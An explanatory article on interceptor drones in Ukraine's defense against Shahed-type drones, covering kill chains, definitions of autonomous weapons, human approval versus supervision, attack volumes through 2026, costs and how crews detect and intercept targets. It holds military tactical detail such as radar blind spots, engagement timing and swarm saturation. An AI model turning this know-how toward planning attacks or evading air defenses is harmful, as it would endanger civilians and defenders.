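# Interceptor drones and the shift from point defense toward autonomous hunting

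## What are point defense, interceptor drones and autonomous hunting?

Point defense uses short-range weapons to protect one site or vehicle from threats that come close. Examples include a machine gun beside a power station and the rapid-fire cannon that a warship uses against anything that gets past its missiles. An interceptor drone is a small unmanned aircraft sent out to destroy or disable another aircraft, usually a drone.

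For years, defenses against attack drones consisted mainly of guns and missiles placed around the things they protected. Since 2025, interceptor drones have taken over much of that work, especially in Ukraine. Their best-known target is the Shahed-type drone, a long-range, one-way attack drone of Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran. Its propeller versions cruise at about 185 km/h. Software now handles more of each interception, and a few weapons now hunt autonomously, meaning they search an area, select a target and attack it without a person choosing that target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. This makes it hard to discuss whether heavier attacks push defenders toward autonomous hunting, so it is better to start with the steps common to every air defense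 engagement.

### One gun and one power station

A single truck-mounted machine gun might guard a power station. Ukrainian crews shoot down many Shahed-type drones at night with guns like this, according to *Better Late Than Never, US and Allies Race toward Ukrainian Counter-Shahed Tech*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. When a drone approaches, the crew has to complete a series of steps that armed forces call a kill chain.

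Sources divide the chain into different steps. *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study of American drone defenses, adds separate steps for identification and for deciding whether to attack again. For the gun, six steps are enough: detect, track, identify, select, engage and check the result.

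Detection is often the hardest part. Existing air defense radars are designed to detect fast jets at high altitude and can easily miss a small, slow drone. So Ukraine also uses an extensive network of microphones on cell phone towers to pick up the distinctive sound of Shahed-type drones.

Tracking turns a rough detection, such as a noise somewhere to the north, into the continuously updated position, course and speed that a crew needs to aim a gun. In practice, microphones show roughly where to look, and a more precise sensor, either a radar or a camera with a laser rangefinder, takes over from there.

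Identification means determining what the object is. A camera can show the model of drone unless fog, rain or cloud blocks its view. Radar gives speed and altitude, which the crew or its software can compare with records of known types. Friendly aircraft may also be flying, and Pettyjohn and Campbell note that telling friend from foe is particularly hard where both sides fly the same commercial models, as in Ukraine.

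Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object. It is separate from identification, although with one hostile drone and one gun it follows so quickly that the two look like a single step. A crew may know that a drone is hostile and still not fire at it, because another gun has a better shot or because the wreck would fall on houses. With five drones in the air, selection is a large part of the crew's work.

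Then the crew engages, which for a gun means aiming ahead of the drone and firing. A rangefinder or fire control radar helps, and so does ammunition with a proximity fuse, which bursts near the drone so the gunner doesn't need a direct hit. If the gun has a range of three kilometers, a Shahed-type drone flying straight toward it at 185 km/h crosses that distance in 58 seconds. Last, the crew checks whether the drone is coming down and fires again if it isn't. The whole sequence usually takes minutes.

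Short range is the main limit on the harm this gun can do. Whatever mistake the crew or its aiming computer makes, the rounds land within a few kilometers of the power station, and the gun has no target until something flies within that range.

### Flying out to meet the target

Giving the crew an interceptor drone barely changes detection, tracking and identification. A radar or other outside sensor supplies a cue, meaning the target's position and course, and the operator launches the interceptor toward the target. The Ukrainian Sting reaches 343 km/h and can engage a target up to 25 km away, according to a catalogue that Butterworth-Hayes compiled in spring 2026, mostly from manufacturers' figures. If a Sting took off when the attacker was 25 km out and flew straight at it, the two would meet in a little under three minutes, about 16 km from the power station. A real interception takes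 longer because the interceptor has to climb and maneuver.

The area in which the weapon can do damage has grown about seventyfold, as its radius has increased from 3 km to 25 km. The interceptor also takes minutes to reach its target, and in that time the target may turn, a different drone may cross the camera's view, or the radio link may fail. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor depends on its seeker, which is the camera, heat sensor or small radar that detects the target. Many of the models in the catalogue carry a warhead and can be used only once, though a few are reusable. One, made by Besomar, carries a shotgun.

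In this example a person still picked the target before launch. Suppose instead that the crew launches an interceptor with no target in view and lets it circle. An interceptor that can wait in the air like this is called a loitering interceptor. Pettyjohn and Campbell regard the ability to launch before an attack arrives and wait overhead as the primary advantage of counter-drone drones, provided they have enough endurance to stay up and enough speed to catch what comes. Suppose further that the interceptor's software attacks the first object that matches a stored description. The person who launches it can then choose only a description, a place and a length of time, because there is no target yet.

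An interceptor that circles an area is hunting autonomously only if it selects its own targets. If it sends images to an operator who chooses the target, circling just lets it wait in a more useful place.

### Six limits

Six limits distinguish the three weapons and work equally well for comparing other weapons. The two simplest are where the weapon may act and for how long.

The kind of target an interceptor drone may attack matters because some targets are easier to misidentify than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross explained the reasoning to governments in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A missile, tank or warship is military by nature, so it is much less likely to turn out to be civilian when struck. A bus that carried soldiers may since have gone back to carrying civilians. A Shahed-type drone also carries less risk of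 such a mistake, but a small quadcopter of a model that hobbyists also fly is harder to classify, at least by appearance.

The next limit is whether a person or the software selects the target. Another is whether the weapon may attack again or choose a different target without human approval if its attack fails or the target disappears. The last is whether people can recall the weapon after launch.

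Diplomats in a United Nations expert group, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), have arrived at much the same list. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, proposes limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake autonomously. It also proposes that states ensure they can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself. The list leaves out who selects the target because that is already part of the draft's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

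The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later United Nations meeting. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries supported the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Talks in November did not settle whether any future measures will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

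| Limit | Gun beside the power station | Interceptor drone from the same site | Weapon that circles until it detects a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it may act | Within gun range, a few kilometers | Out to about 25 km for a Sting | Anywhere in the search area its crew has set |
| For how long | Under a minute for each drone that flies in | One flight, commonly 10 to 30 minutes | Until a set time, or until fuel or battery runs out |
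| Kinds of target | Aircraft that the crew has identified as hostile | The aircraft in the cue | Anything that matches the stored description |
| Who selects the target | The crew | The operator | The software |
| Attack again or choose another | Yes, and the crew decides each time | Only if the operator redirects it, or if the model is reusable | Possibly, without asking, if its software allows |
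| Recall | The crew can stop firing, but not call back rounds | Yes, while the radio link holds | Only with a working link or a built-in cut-off |

Most of the gun's entries follow from its design, but most of the circling weapon's entries are settings that people can tighten or loosen without building a new weapon. For example, they can restrict it to a small area for twenty minutes and ban second attacks. Engineers might call a weapon with such tight settings a bounded system, meaning that people have fixed its place, time, targets and permitted actions in advance.

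### Automation and autonomous hunting

Automation means that software performs a step a person used to perform. Autonomous hunting requires software to decide what to attack, so a weapon can be highly automated without hunting autonomously.

Under U.S. military rules, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software does nearly everything in the chain except select the targets. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes in this category systems whose software finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, alerts the operator to them, ranks the selected ones, times the shot and steers the weapon in its last seconds (terminal guidance). An operator must decide which individual targets or specific groups of targets to select.

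Real interceptors fall at different points along this range. Butterworth-Hayes describes the Ukrainian Zerov-8 as using software to highlight a target on the screen and keep tracking it while the pilot chooses the approach. The Latvian Blaze detects its target and locks on by itself, then attacks once an operator confirms. The Bagnet, also Ukrainian, launches automatically, flies until it has the target in view and rams it. But if a person has already marked a particular drone on a radar screen, the Bagnet is not hunting, because it automates the flight and the collision but not the choice of target.

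Autonomous hunting does not need advanced software. The Israeli Harpy, a weapon from the early 1990s that sought out and attacked radar transmitters, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security.

Human target selection means choosing particular objects rather than a description that objects might match. Under the American directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but a class or model of aircraft does not count as such a group. If an operator orders an attack on the three drones now crossing the river, a human has selected the targets, but if the order is to attack any Shahed-type drone that enters the valley tonight, software selects them. The UN delegates made the same distinction when they agreed that a weapon can still fall within their category even if a person set the parameters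 of its targets.

Some cases are hard to classify. Just Security gives the example of a swarm that a brigade sends after a particular tank formation. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. Interceptor drones raise a similar problem when the seeker locks on only after launch. The U.S. Department of Defense treats such munitions as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. Crews can reasonably arrange this over an empty field at night, but in a sky with twenty drones, some of them friendly, the seeker may find a different aircraft from the one the operator selected.

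A weapon's autonomy also depends on what people permit it to do, as well as what it can do. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Used this way, the Altius is semi-autonomous, though the same aircraft could hunt autonomously under other orders.

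### Approval and supervision

People can either approve or supervise an attack that software has prepared. Under approval, often called "human in the loop", the weapon attacks only after someone says yes. Under supervision, often called "human on the loop", it attacks unless someone says no.

A weapon that needs approval to fire and a supervised weapon sound similar, but under the American definition the supervised weapon is autonomous because it selects the target itself, even though an operator can cancel the attack. If the operator is distracted or jamming cuts the link, the weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while the supervised weapon goes ahead. Either can be the worse outcome, since holding fire can let a Shahed-type drone hit a power station, and a needless shot may bring down a friendly aircraft. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive prohibited semi-autonomous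 weapons on unmanned aircraft and vehicles that had lost contact from selecting and attacking anything an operator had not already selected.

Supervision also takes time. Software could select targets for the earlier gun, with its three-kilometer range, while a supervisor watches. The supervisor would have 58 seconds to object if one drone approached, but only about six seconds per drone if ten arrived together. At that pace, a person can shut down the gun but can hardly judge each target individually.

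American policy nonetheless accepts supervision in this situation. It has no general requirement for a human in the loop, although *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) notes that officials and commentators keep citing one. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must normally approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. Supervised weapons are exempt if they select only equipment, not people, as targets and if they defend staffed sites or crewed vehicles against attacks that leave little time to respond or that involve more targets at once than the defense can engage (saturation).

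The 2012 version already allowed supervised weapons to select targets automatically for point defense. The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked defenses in which the weapon is not at the site it protects. That wording could cover an interceptor drone that takes off from a field some way from the power station, and it doesn't specify how far away a weapon can be and still count as local defense. The Pentagon has been under White House orders to review the wording since mid-2026.

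## Why were guns and missiles around fixed sites no longer enough?

A machine gun beside a power station has a reasonable chance of shooting down one slow drone. Since 2024, however, Russia has sent far more drones at Ukraine, and since the summer of 2026 many of them have flown more than twice as fast.

### How many drones Russia launches

From the summer of 2024, the number of long-range drones that Ukraine's Air Force reported each month rose from about 400 to about 2,500, a researcher who monitors the campaign told the Kyiv Independent (*As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, 2026). The daily average was about 115 in the first half of 2025 and 240 in March and April 2026, according to the analysis site Re: Russia (2026).

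Russian drone launches peaked in May 2026. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, counted 7,503 drones that month, while the news agency AFP counted 8,150, according to The European Conservative's *Largest Number of Russian Drones Launched on Ukraine To Date*. Both counts rely on Ukrainian data yet differ by almost 650, so all of these totals are best read as approximate. Launches then fell to 5,744 in June and 4,861 in July. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, thinks they fell mainly because Russia was moving production from piston engines to jets.

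Some launch totals include decoys, which are cheap drones, such as the Gerbera, that draw fire away from the armed ones. Decoys made up about 40% of launches in October 2025, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* (2025). The share was similar in December. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) reports 3,065 strike drones among that month's 5,131 launches. Ukrainian air defenses cannot tell decoys from armed drones, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. A total that includes decoys therefore better measures the defenders' workload, while one that excludes them better measures the danger.

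The Armed Forces of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), counted 6,473 Shahed-type drones for October 2026. The newsletter Owl Insight, in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), counted about 5,980 for the same month, even though its figure includes decoys. Its count is probably lower because it tracks night attacks, and Russia now also attacks by day.

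Jet-powered Shaheds were rare in 2025. Ukrainian air defenses recorded about 180 all year, an officer told Euromaidan Press for *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports around 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. The Air Force reported more than 2,800 for August, about 56% of that month's launches according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026), a daily report from the Institute for the Study of War.

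The number of jet-powered drones launched in June is uncertain. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian industry official put their share of that month's launches at around 15%, which would be about 860 drones. But the Air Force also said that July's number was five times June's. Five times 860 would be 4,300, or nearly every drone launched in July, so the lower figure for June fits better.

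| Month | Long-range drones launched | Jet-powered | What the total includes | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Almost 6,300 | Very few | Strike drones and decoys | Kyiv Dialogue |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | Very few | Strike drones and decoys | Anokhin |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | – | Strike drones and decoys | Welsch |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | About 350 | Strike drones and decoys | Welsch |
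| July 2026 | 4,861 | About 1,500 | Strike drones and decoys | Welsch |
| August 2026 | 4,943 | Over 2,800 | Long-range drones, no separate figure for decoys | ISW |
| October 2026 | 6,473 | About 3,900 | Shahed types only | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 2,809 | Night attacks, with decoys | Owl Insight |

The October jet figure is calculated from the separate interception rates that the Armed Forces published for jet and propeller drones. Those rates fit the overall result only if about 60% of the drones were jets. In mid-November, Ukraine's prime minister forecast up to 6,500 jets for that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). That forecast deserves little weight because it started from a figure of 530 for August, a fifth of the Air Force's number, and exceeds Owl Insight's November total for drones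 of every kind.

Peak days have grown faster than monthly totals. The largest attack of 2025, on the night of 7 September, involved 810 drones. On 13 and 14 May 2026 Russia launched at least 1,428 in about 24 hours, including decoys, according to The Insider's *Russian forces launch record 1,400 drones at Ukraine over 24 hours*. That total combines the 753 drones Ukraine reported during the daytime on 13 May with the 675 it reported the following night. Welsch lists 892 for 13 May, apparently because the day starts at a different hour. Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push* mentions 139 drones from before that period, which bring the daytime figure to 892.

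Some reports give much larger daily numbers. The total in Katola's *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026) exceeds Russia's long-range launches in any month, so nearly all of those drones must be short-range ones used near the front.

### Area

The earlier example assumed a reach of 3 km, which is generous for a machine gun. With a reach of 2 km, a gun covers π × 2², or about 12.6 km². Dividing the area of an 850 km² city, roughly the size of Kyiv, by that figure gives 68 guns, but circles must overlap to leave no gaps, so even the most efficient pattern takes about 82.

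The same gun covers less ground when a drone flies higher. Against a drone at 1.5 km, it reaches only 1.3 km across the ground, which cuts its coverage to 5.5 km². Above 2 km, it can't hit anything. Russia flew its Geran drones low to complicate radar coverage and high to make Ukraine fire expensive missiles, according to *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London.

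A defender could put guns around the edge of the city instead of throughout it. If the city were a circle, 26 guns spaced 4 km apart would cover the whole edge. But a drone that passed midway between two guns would be in range for only an instant, and Russia can choose where its drones cross.

Cities are only part of what needs protecting. In autumn 2025 Russia increasingly attacked smaller regional energy facilities, and by the summer of 2026 it had destroyed more than 200 gas stations, according to Welsch. It was also hitting railways, ports and parcel depots. Point defense needs at least one weapon at each site, and there are far fewer gun crews than gas stations.

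A weapon with a radius of 20 km, a little less than the Sting's, covers 1,257 km². That is a hundred times as much as the gun covers, so a single site could reach every part of the city. An interceptor drone takes minutes to fly that far, however, so its range is useful only with early warning. Many anti-aircraft missiles reach at least as far as a Sting and get there much sooner, so area explains why Ukraine needed something besides guns, but not why it didn't use more missiles.

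### Time

A drone flying straight at the gun crosses the gun's 2 km range in about 39 seconds at 185 km/h and 18 seconds at 400 km/h.

Sources disagree about how fast the jets are, probably in part because some give top speeds. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence puts them at around 400 km/h (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September*, 2026). The Kyiv Independent gives 500 km/h for the Geran-4 and 600 km/h for the Geran-5, while *Drone Saturation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives up to 550–600 km/h for the older Geran-3. At 600 km/h, the gun has 12 seconds. A Ukrainian lawmaker said the newest model may reach 1,000 km/h, which would leave seven seconds (Mukhina, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, 2026). Upgraded Geran-2s, which are propeller-driven, also reach about 400 km/h when they dive from altitude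 at the end of their flight.

Aiming also gets harder. If the rounds take three seconds to arrive, the gunner has to aim about 150 m ahead of a Geran-2, but 330 m ahead of a jet at 400 km/h.

Faster drones can cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Speed alone can't explain a drop that large. If a drone flies at 400 km/h instead of 185, a minute shrinks to 28 seconds, and even at 600 km/h the crew has more than 18. A drone at 400 km/h covers about 670 m in six seconds, so the six-second figure is best read as a worst case in which the crew notices the drone very late, perhaps because it came in low behind trees or buildings.

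Defenders are short of time well before the drone reaches the gun. Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that a delay of several dozen seconds may make it impossible to intercept a target flying at 500 to 700 km/h. If a commander takes 30 seconds to assign a target flying at 600 km/h, it travels 5 km in that time, farther than any machine gun reaches.

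### Saturation

If a gun crew needs 12 seconds to aim, fire, check the result and swing to the next target, it can stop only a few drones that arrive together, even if every burst brings one down. Drones flying side by side at 185 km/h take 39 seconds to reach the gun after entering its range, so the crew can stop three of them. At 400 km/h, it can stop one. With six seconds' warning, it can't finish the first engagement.

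Drones usually arrive over a longer period, which gives the crew more time in total. According to Welsch, it is not uncommon for up to 50 drones to approach Odesa over the Black Sea within 30 seconds. A gun crew would have 69 seconds between the first propeller drone coming into range and the last one reaching the gun, enough time to stop five. Against jets flying at 400 km/h, it would have 48 seconds, enough to stop four. Stopping all 50 would take ten guns against propeller drones or 13 against jets, all within reach of the same route.

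Guns spread across a city cannot gather like that. A column of 50 drones flying straight to the center of the 850 km² city would come within range of only about four of its 68 guns. Even if each of those four shot down five drones, 30 would get through, while the other 64 guns would have nothing to shoot at. If 20 of the 50 were decoys, the guns would still have to spend as much time on each decoy they engaged as on a real drone.

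These calculations overstate how well guns perform, because real bursts often miss. They also leave out every other weapon, and Ukraine's full mix of defenses has done better than one would expect from guns alone. Welsch found that, up to early June 2026, Russia's largest attacks were no more successful than its smaller, scattered ones. By then Ukraine was using interceptor drones on a large scale, and most of the attacking drones were still propeller-driven.

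Russia can also wear defenders down without overwhelming them. Around Kharkiv, its forces have reportedly launched one or two drones at a time to keep air raid alerts running around the clock. More recently, they have sent small groups of jets to different regions. Gun crews have to stay ready throughout, including on the many nights when nothing comes within 2 km.

### Cost

Guns mostly escape the cost problem, because a burst of machine gun fire is cheap. It falls on missiles.

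CSIS estimates that a propeller-driven Shahed costs about $35,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Exactly Did Russia Achieve by Striking Ukraine's Infrastructure*, while Frontliner reports $50,000–70,000. A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000–3,000. The Kyiv Independent puts the price of a Sting interceptor drone at around $2,300, and *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a lower price. Anti-aircraft missiles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, according to Euromaidan Press, and the most capable cost far more.

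A $300,000 missile costs six times as much as a $50,000 Shahed and 120 times as much as a $2,500 decoy. Firing one such missile at each of the 7,503 drones launched in May 2026 would have cost about $2.25 billion, while firing three Sting interceptor drones at each would have cost about $52 million. The Sting figure leaves out the radars, launch sites and crews, which interceptor drones need in large numbers, but the difference of about $2.2 billion would pay for many of them.

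Price ratios between missiles and drones can mislead, because a $300,000 missile is worth using if it saves a transformer that a city depends on through the winter. Supply is a harder limit than price. An engineer working on Ukrainian interceptors told the Kyiv Independent that relying on mostly Western missiles against jets would be unsustainable because they are expensive and production is limited.

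The 2026 Gulf war showed how quickly missile stocks can run down. In the first week, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and nearly 2,000 drones at American bases and Israeli cities. Livingstone reports President Zelensky as saying that the defenders used over 800 Patriot missiles in three days, more than Ukraine had received in four years of war. She puts the cost of the missiles used in those three days in the billions of dollars, which implies more than $2 million per Patriot.

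The 800 figure is weak evidence that crews wasted Patriots on drones, because it doesn't separate shots at drones from shots at ballistic missiles, which Patriots are meant to stop. Two shots at each of 500 ballistic missiles would more than account for the total. Still, Iranian drones got through sophisticated American defenses and did billions of dollars in damage, according to the Kyiv Independent. The United States brought in Ukrainian interceptors and specialists to help protect its bases, and by March the Pentagon was in talks to buy interceptor drones from Ukraine.

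Ukraine felt the effects as well. Welsch reports that the war used up a large share of the world's available ballistic missile interceptors while Ukraine's own Patriot stocks were falling. Every Patriot interceptor Ukraine fires at a drone leaves one fewer for ballistic missiles, and Ukraine has no cheap substitute.

### What guns and missiles still do better

Interceptor drones are far too slow to stop ballistic missiles, which is reason enough to keep anti-aircraft missiles. In July 2026 Russia fired 123 ballistic missiles and 253 cruise missiles, and Welsch estimates that drones caused only about 28% of the destruction that month.

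Missiles also handle jet-powered drones more easily than interceptor drones do. Oleksii Kolesnyk, head of the Ukrainian firm Reactive Drones, told Euromaidan Press that for conventional air defense a jet-powered drone is "simply another aerial target", much like the cruise missiles it already shoots down. An interceptor drone has to chase its target, and in late August most of Ukraine's cheap models could not catch a jet. Zelensky said at the time that Ukraine was relying mainly on combat aircraft against them. In October Ukraine was still pressing Germany for more IRIS-T missiles, and it said that munitions deliveries had kept its F-16 fighters effective against drones.

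Gun rounds are much faster than any of these drones, so a gun doesn't have to chase its target as an interceptor drone does. Bad weather also hampers interceptor drones, according to RUSI, whereas a gun with its own radar can keep firing through fog. When Russia sent about 800 drones and decoys in one attack in September 2025, interceptor drones brought down 150 of them. Small arms, automatic cannons, aircraft and other defenses had to deal with the rest.

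## How does an interceptor drone find and hit its target?

A gun crew can wait for a drone to fly into range, but an interceptor crew has to locate it several minutes earlier because the interceptor needs that long to reach the drone. Radars, microphones and the people who monitor them do most of the finding, since the interceptor's camera helps only over the last kilometer or so.

### Detecting the drone

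Ukraine's acoustic network may be the first to detect a propeller-driven Shahed-type drone crossing into the country at night. General James Hecker, while commander of US air forces in Europe, said the network had about 9,500 smartphone-based sensors, according to the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua. A central computer calculates flight paths from the sensor data and sends them to crews' tablets. The military news site SOFX reports a price of $400–500 per sensor, which puts the total for all 9,500 below $5 million. NATO has committed money for 15,000 newer sensors, an engineer on the project told UNITED24 Media. Unlike radars, microphones emit no signal that Russia could use to locate them.

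But sound takes nearly nine seconds to travel 3 km, and by then a drone flying at 185 km/h is about 450 m from where it made the noise. A position that old is good enough for an early warning, but a crew needs radar to direct an interceptor.

Ukrainian crews mainly use radars that measure a target's altitude as well as its direction and distance, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026). These radars detect drones tens of kilometers away and can track the interceptor at the same time, so the crew can steer it toward the target. Each crew works in a zone tied to a particular radar. Data from dozens of radars also goes to situation centers, where representatives of different units decide which weapons to use.

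Russia has learned to fly Shaheds below radar coverage. The commander of one interception company told Ukrainska Pravda that some now fly as low as 100 m, where trees and hills hide them, and that a drone can be almost overhead without appearing on radar. Near the front, units keep moving their radars to protect them from attack, and overlapping radars interfere with one another. Even after a Shahed appears on radar, crews have only a few minutes before it leaves their range, according to The Star's *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026).

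### How a cue goes stale

A ground radar can typically locate a target to within a few hundred meters, according to *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026). But programs that show a target's flight path can be off by a kilometer, said Luka, a Ukrainian serviceman training on the American Merops interceptor, in LB.ua's *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026). He trusted the radar's own data most, provided the radar was properly calibrated and had a decent operator.

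The target also keeps moving after the radar has measured its position. In five seconds, a propeller drone flying at 185 km/h travels about 257 m, and a jet drone at 400 km/h travels about 556 m. If the drone flies straight, software can correct for most of this by moving the estimated position along the same course at the same speed. But if the drone turned by 30 degrees just after the last measurement, the prediction would be off by about 133 m for the propeller drone and 288 m for the jet after five seconds. The area to search grows with the square of the error, so it would be nearly five times as large for the jet.

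Whether such errors matter depends on how far away the interceptor's seeker can recognize the target. Manufacturers quote distances of roughly 300 to 1,500 m. The camera on the interceptor built by van Hamersveld and colleagues has a 60-degree field of view, so it covers a width of about 580 m at a distance of 500 m and about 350 m at 300 m. If the cue may be wrong by 300 m to either side, the camera covers nearly all the target's possible positions at once from 500 m, but little more than half of them from 300 m. If the seeker can recognize the target only from 300 m, the pilot therefore has to sweep the camera or the whole aircraft from side to side while the target keeps moving.

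With their previous interceptor, Luka's crew had to spot the target from about 200 m. The cue to its location could be off by a kilometer, so he called a shootdown "a huge stroke of luck". A teammate said Merops makes the job 50% easier because it locks on from farther away.

### Launch

An interceptor crew usually has three or four people. The pilot flies the drone, the navigator follows the target on the radar screen, a technician prepares the drone and an engineer arms the warhead. They take up position before the attack arrives. A multicopter takes off vertically on several propellers, and the crew can launch it within a minute once it is on its pad. One crew told UNITED24 Media that it needs about 30 seconds.

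Crews need about 15 minutes to prepare a fixed-wing interceptor and about as long again to reload the catapult. These interceptors are also slow (160–180 km/h, according to Ukrainska Pravda), but can stay up for more than an hour. Crews therefore use them mostly against reconnaissance drones that circle at 2,000–5,000 m, and send multicopters against groups of Shaheds. A multicopter pilot has about ten minutes for the whole flight, according to ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026).

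The figures below come from manufacturers. Butterworth-Hayes compiled most of them, and *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports those for the JetKiller.

| Interceptor | Manufacturer | Top speed | Range | Endurance | Recognition distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striker S | TechEx | 270 km/h | Over 20 km | – | Over 300 m |
| Stalker | TechEx | 350 km/h | 25 km | – | 500 m |
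| Bullet | General Cherry | 309 km/h | 17–20 km | Up to 25 min | Up to 600 m |
| Nightmare V3 | Aerlijn | 280–300 km/h | 10 km | – | Up to 800 m |
| AirPro | General Cherry | Over 200 km/h | – | Up to 35 min | Up to 1,500 m by day |
| Octopus 100 | TAF Industries | Over 300 km/h | 30 km | 15 min | – |
| P1-SUN JetKiller | Skyfall | 370 km/h | 30 km | 15 min | – |
| Gaarpia (fixed-wing) | UkrDefense | 200 km/h | – | Up to 100 min | – |

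These are best-case figures, and no interceptor is likely to reach all of its maximums in the same flight. A Bullet flying at 309 km/h for 25 minutes would cover nearly 130 km, more than six times its stated range. Top speeds also vary between sources. For the P1-SUN family, Butterworth-Hayes gives up to 450 km/h, while Euromaidan Press' *Newly-announced Litavr interceptor is a model microcosm of Ukraine’s drone innovation programs* gives 310 km/h.

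### Flying to the meeting point

An interceptor takes four minutes to fly 20 km at 300 km/h. In that time, a propeller-driven Shahed covers about 12 km, and a jet at 400 km/h covers about 27 km. The crew therefore has to steer toward the target's predicted position and keep correcting the prediction. In the experiments in *Real-Time Sampling-based Online Planning for Drone Interception* (2025), a defending drone that chased the target's current position had a low success rate.

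A crew that launches late can still catch a propeller drone. If the Shahed is 2 km ahead, an interceptor flying at 300 km/h gains on it at 115 km/h and catches it in just over a minute, after flying about 5 km.

Jets leave the crew much less time to launch. Suppose a jet flying at 400 km/h will pass 5 km to one side of the launch site. An interceptor that flies at 300 km/h can meet it only by taking off while the jet is at least 4.4 km short of its closest point to the site, even ignoring the time needed to climb. The jet covers another 6.7 km during a minute of preparation, so the crew has to commit by the time it is about 11 km short of that point. If they commit later, the interceptor can't reach the jet unless the jet slows down or turns.

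Meeting the jet head-on avoids the chase but leaves very little time to aim. Lange, who tests interceptor drones, gives the example of an interceptor flying at 250 km/h toward a jet-powered Geran-4 flying at 400 km/h. Their closing speed is 650 km/h, so if the seeker detects the jet at 500 m, the interceptor has 2.8 seconds before impact. An interceptor approaching a propeller drone from behind with a closing speed of 115 km/h has almost 16 seconds over the same distance.

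Several interceptors built for jets are still slower than a jet at full speed. The JetKiller reaches 370 km/h. The British-Ukrainian Griffen, which is also jet-powered, has a reported speed of more than 350 km/h, according to Unmanned Airspace. Its first kill was a propeller-driven Geran-2, according to sUAS News' *British-Ukrainian interceptor ‘Griffen’ successfully intercepts Russian kamikaze drone* (2026). Even so, Ukrainian interceptor drones reportedly first shot down jet-powered Shaheds on 30 November 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s interceptor drone downs Russia’s jet-propelled Shahed UAV in historic first* (2025). The senior instructor at the Merops training site told LB.ua that ordinary interceptors sometimes succeed because jets slow down to maneuver and because electronic warfare can make the jets lose control and fly in circles. Ukraine is also building faster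 interceptors. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, announced in August 2026 that jet-powered models capable of 600 km/h were in combat testing, according to the Kyiv Independent.

During the flight, the navigator talks the pilot toward the target and, in some crews, keeps a directional antenna pointed at the interceptor to maintain the video link. Bower and Martire, two American soldiers who took a Ukrainian course on the P1-SUN, found that only about six to eight aircraft can share the usual 5.8 GHz video band in one area before congestion becomes serious (*Interceptor Training and Employment*, 2026). Jamming makes GPS unreliable, so some models, including the Ukrainian Litavr, have other means of navigation and connect to ground radar systems.

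### The search with the seeker

Near the predicted meeting point, the crew switches from radar to the interceptor's camera to look for the target. *Meet the underground squad*, published by the British radio station Vibe 107.6, describes a night interception with a Sting. The radar gave the crew only a rough idea of where to look. The pilot zoomed the thermal camera out, and the navigator spotted the heat of the Shahed's engine as a white dot on the screen. The pilot then maneuvered behind the Shahed and began closing in.

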